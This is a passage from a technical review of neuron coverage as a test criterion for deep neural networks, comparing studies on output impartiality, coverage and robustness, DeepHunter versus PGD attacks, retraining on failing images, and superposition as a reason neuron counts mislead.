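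Neither study isolates the effect of coverage, because neither ran the same tool with and without its coverage goal. DeepJanus, a generator with no such goal, also did badly on SVHN. People accepted 61% of its images as valid, and only 9% of those kept their label. Generating tests by altering images risks producing invalid images or images that no longer match their labels, and testers can't detect either problem from coverage scores.

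### Output impartiality

A test set can consist of natural images and still reveal little if the network gives the same answer to nearly all of them. Harel-Canada and colleagues call the evenness of the predictions output impartiality. If P_k is the share of images that the network assigns to class k, and |C| is the number of classes, then

$$OI=-\frac{\sum_k P_k\log P_k}{\log|C|}$$

The numerator is the entropy of the predictions and the denominator is the maximum possible entropy, so OI runs from 0 to 1. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) With ten classes, OI is 1 if every class gets a tenth of the predictions, 0.30 if two classes get half each, and 0 if one class gets them all.

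The study's abstract lists "more biased prediction preferences" among the effects of higher coverage, but the correlations weakly suggest the opposite. Harel-Canada and colleagues count 21 of the 64 as negative, which leaves about twice as many positive ones. Only 3 are strong and positive, but all eight averages, one for each attack and threshold, are positive, ranging from 0.01 to 0.35.

Part of the reason is that impartiality depends on whether the attack works. If the attack fails, an accurate network still predicts every class about equally often, because the test sets start out balanced. If it succeeds, the wrong predictions can pile up in a few classes. On several networks, the correlations of coverage with impartiality are therefore close to a mirror image of those with attack success:

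| Network and attack | NC correlated with | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet10, CW | attack success | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| | impartiality | 0.77 | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.02 |
| DenseNet121, CW | attack success | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| | impartiality | 0.79 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| FCNet5, PGD | attack success | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.32 |
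| | impartiality | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| ResNet56, CW | attack success | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| | impartiality | −0.27 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Coverage strongly predicted failures in only two settings, both on FCNet10, and these were also the two in which it most clearly predicted unbalanced answers. The exception is ResNet56, whose higher-coverage sets under CW, at thresholds of 0.2 and above, had more failures and more balanced answers but were also clearly less natural.

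### The experiment with the digit 8

The claim that coverage causes bias rests mainly on one further experiment. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspected that some digits activate more neurons than others, and that an attack rewarded for coverage would therefore push images towards those digits. They measured NC on 100 MNIST images of each digit at ten thresholds and ranked the digits from highest coverage to lowest. On average, 8 ranked highest (2.1) and 6 lowest (8.6).

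They then took 30 images of each digit, all of which Conv2DNet classified correctly, and altered them with the coverage term switched on. NC at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, to 0.34. The share of images that the network labelled as 8 rose from 10% to 45%, while 6, 1 and 9 were among the rarest predictions, as the ranking had suggested. The study reports a resulting impartiality of 0.26.

The score of 0.26 can't be right under the study's own definition. If one class has 45% of the predictions, the entropy score can range only from 0.30, when a single other class has the rest, to 0.82, when the other nine classes share the rest evenly. The 0.26 may be the shortfall from perfect balance, since 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 falls within that range. The predictions were certainly skewed, but perhaps much less than 0.26 implies.

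The explanation is plausible, but the experiment lacks a control. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't report how many of the same 300 images the network would have classified as 8s after an ordinary attack, and it may tend to classify noisy digits as 8s anyway. In their main data, coverage and impartiality are almost uncorrelated for the same network at the same threshold (−0.02 under CW and 0.11 under PGD).

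Ming Yan and colleagues found that NC rises with the number of classes in a test set of fixed size, so a tester who selects existing images for high coverage should tend to get a more varied set. A tester who alters images to raise coverage risks the skew towards 8, but can detect it by counting the predictions for each class.

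## Coverage, adversarial robustness and retraining

Testers who collect failing images usually hope to improve the network. Coverage could help in three ways. Networks on which a test set reaches high coverage might be more robust than others. A search guided by coverage might find more failures than an attack guided by gradients. Retraining on high-coverage images might repair a network's weaknesses. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

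### Whether networks with higher coverage are more robust

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared coverage and robustness across 100 image classifiers. They trained 14 networks on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, from small LeNets to a 101-layer ResNet. They attacked each one with FGSM, JSMA and CW, and used the adversarial examples from each attack to retrain a separate copy, which gave four versions of every network. They computed 25 metrics, eight of them for coverage. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

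Two of the metrics measure robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how far an image can change before the network might mislabel it, so a higher score is better. It doesn't depend on any particular attack. The global Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's outputs can move when the input moves, so a lower value is better. For a layer in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, it is

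$$\alpha=\max_k\sum_i|w_{ik}|$$

where w_ik is the weight that neuron k gives to the output of neuron i. In a simple chain of layers, the constants multiply. If two layers have constants of 3 and 2, the network's constant is 6, and a change of 0.01 in every pixel can move an output by at most 0.06.

NC had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with Kendall's coefficients between −0.16 and −0.29. It had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, KMNC, TKNC and likelihood-based surprise also correlated negatively with CLEVER. Only SNAC had a positive correlation with CLEVER, which was weak on CIFAR-10 and absent on MNIST.

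A coefficient of −0.16 means that the network with higher coverage is the less robust one in about 58% of pairs. At −0.29 the figure is just under 65%. The weaker end of this range is close to what chance would produce, since about one coefficient in twenty would exceed 0.18 in size among 56 unrelated networks (the number for MNIST). Each design also appears in four versions, so the 100 networks provide less independent evidence than 100 unrelated networks would.

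A more important limitation is that Dong and colleagues measured every network on the standard test set for its dataset, so for each dataset the images stayed the same and coverage varied only because the networks did. This is like running one set of tests on a hundred programs to see whether the programs with higher coverage have fewer bugs. It doesn't show whether a test set that covers more of a given network finds more of its faults.

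Coverage can differ greatly between networks of similar accuracy. In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) measured NC on two CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1,000 test images each. NC was 41.9% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on ResNet-20, although their accuracies were 92.8% and 91.7%. A correlation across designs may therefore largely reflect differences in architecture. Dong and colleagues also found that some correlations changed sign with the design, particularly between the GoogLeNets and the other networks.

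### How far the criteria agree with one another

If two criteria always ranked test sets in the same order, a tester would need only the one that is faster to compute. Dong and colleagues found that NC, KMNC, TKNC and both forms of surprise correlated positively with one another across their networks. NBC and SNAC had a medium or strong correlation with each other but little with the rest.

Shenao Yan and colleagues obtained a different grouping in their 2020 study of coverage and model quality. Kendall's coefficient is 0.94 between NBC and SNAC, but KMNC also has coefficients of 0.79 and 0.77 with these two. Yan and colleagues describe NBC and SNAC as having weak or no correlation with the other criteria, which doesn't match these numbers. They computed NC at five thresholds alongside seven other measures, and only ten of the resulting 66 pairs have a coefficient of +0.4 or more. NC at a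 threshold of 0.3 has a coefficient of −0.35 with NC at 0.9, so the choice of threshold can partly reverse the ranking.

The negative coefficients are odd, because Shenao Yan and colleagues describe adding images step by step and recording each criterion as the set grows. None of these scores can fall as images are added, so on a single network no two of them could move in opposite directions. Yan and colleagues probably pooled measurements from different networks, in which case the coefficients partly reflect differences between architectures, as in the study by Dong and colleagues.

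The agreement between NBC and SNAC follows from their definitions. With L again for the neurons that tests drive below their training range,

$$NBC=\tfrac12\left(SNAC+\frac{|L|}{|N|}\right)$$

so SNAC is one of the two parts of NBC. The formula also answers a question that Shenao Yan and colleagues leave open, whether any of these criteria has a strict order of strength like those for code. Tests that follow every path through a program also run every statement. In the same way, NBC can reach 100% only if the tests push every neuron above and below its training range, and then SNAC must be 100% as well.

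### How DeepHunter searches for failures

Fault-finding tools test coverage more directly than comparisons between networks do. DeepHunter applies the coverage-guided loop of ordinary fuzzers to batches of images, favouring batches it has rarely used. It alters a sample of images from a batch, records those that the network now misclassifies and removes them from the search. The remaining altered images form a new batch, which joins the pool only if it raises coverage. An image can therefore accumulate alterations over several rounds, but only while the network still classifies it correctly.

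Xie and colleagues limit changes to the images to keep them meaningful. An image may undergo only one rotation, shift, scaling or shear. Its contrast, brightness, blur or noise may be changed any number of times, within a limit on pixel values. If these changes affect only a small share of the pixels, those pixels may take any value. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a fixed fraction of the full range, 20% by default.

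The researchers ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each of seven networks with each of six criteria. One criterion, bottom-k neuron coverage (BKNC), was new. It measures the share of neurons that have ever been among the k least active in their layer. The table gives average coverage before and after the search, and the total number of different failing images.

| Criterion that guided the search | Average coverage at the start | Average coverage at the end | Failing images found |
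|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| KMNC | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| NBC | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| SNAC | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| TKNC | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| BKNC | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

DeepHunter raises coverage and finds failures, but in the table, larger gains in coverage don't correspond to more failures. KMNC coverage rose by 47 percentage points and BKNC coverage by 4, yet the search guided by KMNC found fewer failures. On the three LeNets, it found 2,400 failing images, compared with 16,300 for BKNC. The time limit may be part of the reason, because a criterion that takes longer to compute leaves less time for trying images.

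On ResNet-20, the search guided by NC found no failures. Xie and colleagues explain that after 24 batches, no new image raised NC, so nothing more entered the pool. Every later image was then only one alteration away from an existing batch, and one conservative alteration was rarely enough to cause a misclassification. This suggests that a criterion can also affect the number of failures through how readily it accepts new batches. If it accepts them readily, alterations accumulate and images become harder to classify, whether or not the newly covered neurons are related to the network's weaknesses.

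A search that accepted batches at random would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the comparison of failure counts includes only the six criteria.

Xie and colleagues also tried using DeepHunter to tell better networks from worse ones. They saved three versions of each network at successive stages of training and chose starting images that all three labelled correctly. They then generated tests on the final version and kept the images that it still labelled correctly. When NBC guided the generation, the earliest LeNet-5 scored 88.4% on these images and the middle version scored 96.9%. The two scored almost the same on the ordinary test set, at 98.3% and 98.9%. This result is useful to a tester, but altered images chosen without coverage might have revealed the same gap.

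### DeepHunter against PGD

Shenao Yan and colleagues generated 1,000 images with DeepHunter and 1,000 with PGD for each of eight networks. The table shows the share of these images that each network misclassified. It also shows the size of the largest change to any pixel value in an image, averaged over the images that fooled the network. SADL-1, SADL-2 and SADL-3 are classifiers for SVHN house numbers.

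| Network and dataset | DeepHunter, misclassified | DeepHunter, largest pixel change | PGD, misclassified | PGD, largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 92.5% | 0.986 | 100% | 0.3 |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 90.0% | 0.983 | 100% | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 84.3% | 0.963 | 100% | 0.3 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 3.114 | 88.7% | 0.031 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 3.242 | 99.8% | 0.031 |
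| SADL-1 (SVHN) | 61.7% | 0.689 | 100% | 0.031 |
| SADL-2 (SVHN) | 92.4% | 0.714 | 99.9% | 0.031 |
| SADL-3 (SVHN) | 64.4% | 0.675 | 100% | 0.031 |

PGD had a higher success rate than DeepHunter on seven of the eight networks, by a wide margin on SADL-1 and SADL-3. DeepHunter had the higher rate on VGG-16. Shenao Yan and colleagues write that PGD almost always succeeds on every network. That summary leaves out the VGG-16 exception, which they don't explain.

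Zhou Yang and colleagues repeated and extended this study in 2022. Their paper, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, supports the general result. They added a larger network (ResNet-56), a dataset of higher-resolution satellite images (EuroSAT), and a gradient attack that needs less computation (FGSM). Gradient attacks again caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter (p < 0.001).

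Neither comparison isolates the effect of coverage. PGD follows the gradient of the loss towards a mistake, while DeepHunter makes random changes and uses coverage to decide which batches to keep. A tool that picks its changes at random will usually do worse than one that calculates them, whether or not it uses coverage. The results are good evidence that a tester with access to gradients who wants a high failure rate should use a gradient attack, but weaker evidence that coverage feedback is useless to a tool like DeepHunter.

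### Why pixel changes are a poor measure for rotated images

Shenao Yan and colleagues report that PGD's pixel changes, shown in the table, are 3 to 100 times smaller than DeepHunter's, and they conclude that PGD's images are of better quality. But pixel change is an unfair measure of some of DeepHunter's alterations, as they partly concede.

The measure is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose one row of an image has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 is white. If DeepHunter shifts the image one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Two pixels have changed by 1, the largest possible amount, although the picture looks the same. On MNIST, where digits are nearly white on black, almost any shift or rotation changes at least one pixel by close to 1. Averages of 0.96 to 0.99 would therefore be expected even if people can still read the images easily.

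DeepHunter avoids this problem in its own checks. After rotating or shifting an image, it uses the result as the new reference and measures later pixel changes from there. Shenao Yan and colleagues measured from the original image, so their figures include the rotation or shift that DeepHunter deliberately leaves out. They acknowledge that rotations and shifts inflate the distance while preserving the meaning, and that the distance "is not an ideal metric to use".

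The CIFAR-10 results for DeepHunter and PGD are also probably in different units, so the hundredfold difference between them isn't reliable. PGD's 0.031 is about 8/255, a usual limit when pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale no pixel can change by more than 1, yet DeepHunter's averages exceed 3.

The images are still not equally good. PGD's changes on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are nearly invisible, while many of DeepHunter's are obvious. Whether an obvious change matters depends on the purpose of the test. Cameras will certainly capture tilted house numbers, for example, and a classifier should be able to read them.

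### Failures without new coverage

Two smaller experiments by Shenao Yan and colleagues are more informative about coverage itself. In one, they added PGD images to a test set ten at a time. The coverage metrics NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC rose quickly and then levelled off, while new failures kept appearing. In the other, they changed the gradient attack to also limit the change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all the networks.

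Failures are therefore easy to find without covering new neurons, as we would expect from Li and colleagues' view that adversarial examples exist in every region. This is an important difference from ordinary software, where a crash often depends on reaching code that the tests haven't run. The attack aimed only to cause some mistake on each image, so we don't know whether covering the remaining neurons would have revealed other kinds of failure.

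Unlike the other criteria, TKNP rose in an almost straight line as PGD images were added. The line was nearly the same when Shenao Yan and colleagues added the unaltered starting images instead, so the rise is not evidence that TKNP is sensitive to failures. They concluded that TKNP is almost equivalent to counting the inputs, as Ma and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50 had already suggested.

### Retraining in place of bug fixing

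When a test reveals a bug in a program, a developer can find the faulty line and change it. The test then passes, and the rest of the program mostly behaves as before. A network has no faulty line to change. The usual remedy is to give the failing images their correct labels, add them to the training data and train again:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup A}L(\theta,x,y)$$

Here D is the original training data, A is the set of failing images, θ is the weights and L is the loss. Retraining may change every weight, including those that contributed to correct answers before. Dong and colleagues remark that the retrained network can be quite different from the original, almost a new model. So a test that exposes a mistake isn't necessarily useful for repairing the network.

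Mądry and colleagues' method of adversarial training goes further. Instead of preparing a fixed set A in advance, it attacks the network throughout training:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

The inner part searches the permitted set S for the most damaging change δ, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. As the weights change, the attack finds new weak points. With a fixed set A, however, a network can learn those particular images and remain just as vulnerable to the next attack.

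### Training sets with growing coverage

If the analogy with bug fixing holds, adding images that raise coverage should make a network steadily more robust. Shenao Yan and colleagues tested this by retraining each network on eleven training sets. The first was the original training data. Each later set added to the previous one the 250 adversarial images that raised coverage most, so the last had 2,500 extra images. They measured the quality of each retrained network in eleven ways, including the share of attacks that succeeded and the size of the changes that the attacks needed.

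None of the eleven measures improved steadily. Their correlations with twelve measures of coverage all lay between −0.4 and 0.4, and those for the share of successful attacks lay between −0.2 and 0.2.

Expecting improvement at every step is a strict test, because training involves chance. If each step had an 80% chance of showing a gain, all ten would show one only 11% of the time. The weak correlations are therefore more convincing evidence than the lack of steady improvement. Even so, the experiment added only 2,500 images, equal to about 4% of MNIST's training data. In LeNet-1, the example the paper illustrates, NC at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 was also 100% from the start, so no added image could raise it.

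Dong and colleagues examined the same question in their larger collection. For each attack on each network, they compared the coverage that the adversarial examples added to the test set with the change in robustness after retraining. The only coverage criterion that correlated with the change in robustness was TKNC on CIFAR-10, where larger coverage gains went with smaller gains in the CLEVER score. Improvement on CIFAR-10 also correlated moderately with how well the retrained network kept the original's performance on ordinary images. Comparing added coverage with the change in robustness suits the question better than their comparison across networks, because coverage here varied with the tests, but it still mixes in the effects of three attacks and many network designs.

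Yang and colleagues added the missing control, a group of failing images that don't raise coverage. In each round they altered images, kept those that the current network misclassified, and divided them by whether they covered new neurons. They retrained networks on one group or the other, then repeated the process with the updated networks, as a developer would with successive versions of a program.

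The networks in both groups learned from misclassified images. Images that also covered a new neuron were not significantly better for retraining on any of the eleven measures. The p-values ran from 0.079 to 0.487, so the experiment can't rule out a small advantage.

### What each kind of retraining repaired

Shenao Yan and colleagues compared two ways to repair a network. They retrained one copy of each network on a mixture of original images and images from coverage-guided tools, and trained another with PGD-based adversarial training. The table gives each copy's accuracy on ordinary images, coverage-guided images and PGD images, with the change from the original network in brackets, in percentage points.

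| Network | Training | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | coverage-guided | 98.7% (+0.1) | 90.3% (+2.4) | 0% (0) |
| | PGD | 97.6% (−1.1) | 91.3% (+3.4) | 19.2% (+19.2) |
| LeNet-4 | coverage-guided | 98.7% (+0.1) | 90.1% (+2.3) | 0% (0) |
| | PGD | 96.9% (−1.7) | 88.9% (+1.1) | 9.6% (+9.6) |
| LeNet-5 | coverage-guided | 98.7% (−0.3) | 91.0% (+1.1) | 0% (0) |
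| | PGD | 97.0% (−2.0) | 90.1% (+0.2) | 30.5% (+30.3) |
| VGG-16 | coverage-guided | 10.0% (−82.8) | 9.9% (−47.4) | 10.0% (+8.8) |
| | PGD | 87.8% (−5.0) | 55.9% (−1.4) | 40.9% (+39.7) |
| ResNet-20 | coverage-guided | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| | PGD | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
| SADL-1 | coverage-guided | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| | PGD | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |
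| SADL-2 | coverage-guided | 91.6% (+3.8) | 77.7% (+5.9) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| | PGD | 81.7% (−6.1) | 66.7% (−4.8) | 44.6% (+44.6) |
| SADL-3 | coverage-guided | 94.3% (+1.7) | 84.5% (+5.1) | 1.1% (+1.1) |
| | PGD | 87.7% (−4.9) | 74.1% (−5.2) | 50.6% (+50.6) |

Seven of the eight networks retrained on coverage-guided images stayed at 0 to 1.1% accuracy under PGD attack. The eighth, VGG-16, reached 10%, but it did no better on ordinary images, and guessing among ten classes would also score 10%. Shenao Yan and colleagues report that VGG-16's training failed to converge, which they attribute to the large changes DeepHunter makes to images.

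PGD training raised accuracy under PGD attack by 10 to 51 points. On coverage-guided images, it raised accuracy slightly for the three LeNets and lowered it by 1 to 5 points for the other five networks. Each type of training therefore helped mainly with the type of image it used. LeNet-1 was an exception, since PGD training raised its accuracy on coverage-guided images more than training on those images did.

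The comparison in this experiment is uneven in two ways. PGD training generates new attacks as the weights change, while the coverage-guided images were prepared in advance and mixed into the training data, following the procedure of the original tools. A fixed set of PGD images might have protected a network much less against new PGD attacks. The coverage-guided test images also seem mild. The original LeNet-1 already classified about 88% of them correctly, whereas it misclassified 92.5% of the DeepHunter images in the earlier comparison. The two collections must be different, and the one used here left little room for improvement on MNIST.

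Coverage-guided retraining raised accuracy on ordinary images for five of the eight networks, most clearly on SVHN. The tilted or blurred house numbers probably helped there as any more varied training examples would. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that retraining significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary images, whichever tool produced the tests (p = 0.002). They see the same pattern in the earlier results, but in the table above, coverage-guided retraining lowered this accuracy only for LeNet-5, VGG-16 and ResNet-20.

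### Why gradient-based training misses DeepHunter's failures

Yang and colleagues confirmed that training with gradient attacks doesn't repair the failures that DeepHunter finds. Accuracy on DeepHunter's images was significantly lower after such training (p = 0.024). This is the best argument in these studies for keeping a tool like DeepHunter, because a tester who relied on PGD alone could see a large gain in robustness and miss that the network had become slightly worse at classifying dimmed or tilted images.

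Shenao Yan and colleagues had suggested that the two kinds of tool change images in different ways. PGD changes each pixel slightly, while DeepHunter can also rotate or blur the image. To test this, Yang and colleagues built two restricted versions of DeepHunter. One was limited to what they call differentiable transformations, which change contrast, brightness or individual pixels, or add noise. The other could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image.

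The two versions were about equally good at causing failures (p = 0.45). Gradient-based training protected no better against the first version than against the second. Yang and colleagues conclude that coverage-driven and gradient-based tools find different defects even when they use the same transformations.

There may also be a simpler explanation. Adversarial training protects a network only against changes within the set S, and the gradient attacks and DeepHunter had limits that differed in size as well as in kind. Yang and colleagues allowed their gradient attacks to change a pixel by about 6% of the full range on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT and 3% on SVHN, while DeepHunter's default limit is 20%. A change in brightness can therefore lie well outside the range of changes used in training. On MNIST the gradient limit was 30%. Shenao Yan and colleagues used the same limits on MNIST and SVHN,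 and in their experiment PGD training improved performance on coverage-guided images only for the MNIST networks. This pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three small LeNets.

Coverage plays no part in either explanation. The failures DeepHunter finds could differ from those PGD finds because random changes in lighting and position differ from optimised noise, and the same random changes might reveal the same weaknesses without a coverage criterion.

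### Retraining a person detector

Pavlitskaya and colleagues used a similar procedure without the coverage condition, on a task closer to practical use. They trained YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, on 10,000 photographs of crowds from the CrowdHuman dataset and kept another 5,000 for finding bugs.

A detector can find some people in a picture and miss others, so the researchers used a different definition of failure, based on average precision. This score is high if the detector finds all the people and draws few false boxes. They counted an altered photograph as a bug if its score was at most 60% of the original's, or at most 30% under a stricter definition. For some of the detectors, the altered photograph also had to have higher NC, NBC or SNAC than the original.

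One group of detectors was trained on images with natural alterations, such as changes in brightness, mirroring, small shifts and cropping. Another was trained on images produced by Daedalus, an attack based on CW that fills the detector's output with false boxes. In each group, eight detectors used a coverage condition and two did not. The figures below are average improvements over the original detector's score, relative to that score.

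| Alterations used for retraining | Test images | With a coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | ordinary | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural | corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural | adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Daedalus | ordinary | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Daedalus | corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Daedalus | adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |

The detectors retrained without a coverage condition did better in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are too small to show that coverage does harm. The two detectors in the natural group without a coverage condition improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on adversarial images, so detectors within one group can differ by much more than the groups do. Pavlitskaya and colleagues reasonably claim only that they found no benefit from coverage.

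Their condition is also narrower than the usual idea of coverage, because it requires the altered photograph to activate more neurons than its original. A photograph could pass by activating many neurons that other tests had already covered, or fail even though it activated one that no other test had reached. The result is evidence against selecting individual images for high activation, and less direct evidence against building a varied set.

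Unlike Shenao Yan and colleagues' classifiers, these detectors became more robust to kinds of change they had not been retrained on. Retraining on natural alterations improved the adversarial score almost as much as retraining on Daedalus images. One likely reason is that the bugs came from the 5,000 reserved photographs, which the original detector had not been trained on, so retraining added new scenes as well as failures. The new scenes could also account for some of the 26% gain on ordinary images.

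### Choosing tests by their loss

A tester who wants to improve a network could choose images by how much they are likely to help in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *RobOT*. They argue that a test's value can only be judged together with the retraining step, which most work on testing networks had overlooked. Their tool alternates between generating tests and retraining, and stops when the network's accuracy under attack reaches a preset target or the testing budget runs out.

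RobOT scores an altered image by its loss, on the grounds that adversarial training works best with the most damaging examples. Some starting images are easier to attack than others, so the loss alone would favour alterations of those. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure how close an altered image is to the highest loss available near its starting image. If no pixel may move by more than ε, x₀ is the starting image and g is the gradient of the loss at the altered image x, the measure is

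$$c(x)=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x-x_0,\,g\rangle$$

The first term is the most the loss could rise, as estimated from the gradient, if every pixel moved as far as allowed from the starting image. The second term is the part of that rise already reached at x. If two pixels have gradients of 3 and −1 and a limit of 0.1, the first term is 0.4. If the first pixel has moved up by 0.1 and the second has not moved, the second term is 0.3 and c is 0.1, so the loss could still rise. Once the second pixel moves down by 0.1, c is 0.

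Wang and colleagues report that RobOT increased robustness by 67.02%, an improvement 50.65% higher than that of DeepGini, an earlier tool that prioritises images on which the network is unsure of its answer. The comparison favours RobOT, because they define robustness as accuracy under FGSM and PGD, two attacks that work by raising the loss, and training on high-loss images prepares a network for such attacks. Coverage doesn't help a tester find high-loss images, because it ignores the correct label.

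## Whether a single neuron is the right thing to count

Neuron coverage has mostly failed to track failures, robustness or the benefits of retraining. Part of the reason may be that a neuron is a poor counterpart to a line of code. A statement carries out one definite step when a test runs it and has no effect on the result when the test skips it. A neuron doesn't carry out one definite step when a test activates it, and it can still affect the result when it counts as uncovered.

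A neuron whose activation is below the threshold still affects the output, as Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.4 and a weight of 3, and another has an activation of 0.6 and a weight of 0.1. They contribute 1.2 and 0.06 to the weighted sum in the next layer. At a threshold of 0.5, NC counts only the neuron that contributes 0.06.

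A single neuron can also respond to several different things. Harel-Canada and colleagues reproduce a picture from a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, which shows a neuron that responds strongly to cats, foxes and cars. If a test set contains cats but no foxes or cars, the cats cover this neuron. Adding a car then doesn't increase the neuron's contribution to coverage, even if the network classifies cars badly.

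### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one way that a neuron can become polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features of the input. This can happen through superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

This is possible because a feature can be a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the layer's activations are

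$$a=\sum_i x_iW_i$$

The next layer can read each feature without interference from the others if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer of n neurons has only n such directions. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a large layer can represent far more features if the network can still work with some interference between them.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

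If every direction has length 1 and only feature i is present, the interference with feature j is the cosine of the angle between their directions. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which gives a false signal of 0.31. The other two features are 144 degrees away and give −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. Interference gets worse when several features are present together, but this happens less often as features get rarer. If the five features occur independently, two or more are present in 26% of inputs when each is absent from 80% of inputs, and in 8% when each is absent from 90%.

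The pentagon also shows how NC can be misleading, because it can reach 100% when three of the five features have never appeared. The two dimensions are the neurons, and two of the five feature directions lie at 18 and 90 degrees. An input with only the feature at 18 degrees has activations of 0.95 and 0.31, and one with only the feature at 90 degrees has activations of 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.5, these two inputs cover both neurons.

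In some layers, the choice of what to call a neuron is arbitrary. If the network doesn't apply a function such as ReLU to each activation separately, a developer can rotate the layer's activations without changing the network's output, by undoing the rotation in the weights that follow. But a rotation of 45 degrees can turn activations of 0.6 and 0.6 into 0.85 and 0, so at a threshold of 0.5 the same input covers one neuron instead of two. This matters less for image classifiers, where ReLU usually does act on each neuron and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

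Some neurons in image classifiers have a clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues mention the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and say that such neurons seem much rarer in large language models. They caution that it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. Superposition is also not the only possible cause of mixed neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce them even when a network has more neurons than features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and mixed neurons as related but distinct.

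Mixed neurons are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the poor results. Harel-Canada and colleagues raise it in their discussion, but their experiments don't compare networks with clean neurons to networks with mixed ones.

### One image can cover every neuron

Harel-Canada and colleagues then assume, for the sake of argument, that each neuron detects only one thing. In their example, a driving network has one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single photograph with both a vehicle and a stop sign activates both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. But a test set with only this photograph covers one of four possible combinations, leaving out a vehicle alone, a stop sign alone, and an empty road.

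The missing combinations can matter a lot. Suppose the network has learned to brake for the vehicle in front and to ignore signs. It passes the test because it brakes when shown the photograph, but it would drive through a stop sign on an empty road. A tester relying on NC would have no reason to try that case.

Such an extreme case is rare in real networks because one image usually activates only some of the neurons, as Pei and colleagues found with LeNet-5. But the problem remains in less extreme cases, since NC tracks each neuron separately and doesn't record which neurons were active together.

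Ordinary code has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a program contains two separate if-statements, one test can run the code inside both but follows only one of the four paths, so path coverage is stricter than statement coverage. A network of n neurons that are either on or off has 2ⁿ patterns, far more than any test set could cover even for the small LeNet-4.

### Coarse criteria fill up and fine ones count images

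A tester could count patterns instead of neurons, but then has to decide how large a pattern to record. Suppose, to keep the calculation simple, that each neuron is active on half of all images, independently of the others. A criterion that records the joint state of k neurons has 2ᵏ patterns to cover. The earlier formula for the chance of covering a neuron, with p = 1/2ᵏ, then gives the share of patterns that N images can be expected to reach:

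| Neurons per pattern | Possible patterns | Share reached by 100 images | Share reached by 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9% | 99.99% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

If each pattern covers only a few neurons, the test images produce every possible pattern almost at once, and after that a good test set scores about the same as a mediocre one. If each pattern covers many neurons, the images never produce all the possible patterns, and nearly every image adds a new one. With 20 neurons per pattern, 10,000 images produce about 9,950 different patterns, so the score is little more than a count of the images.

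TKNP is nearly a count of images. At the other extreme, Yuan and colleagues found that the training images alone brought NC to 100% at a threshold of 0.2 on a ResNet for CIFAR-10.

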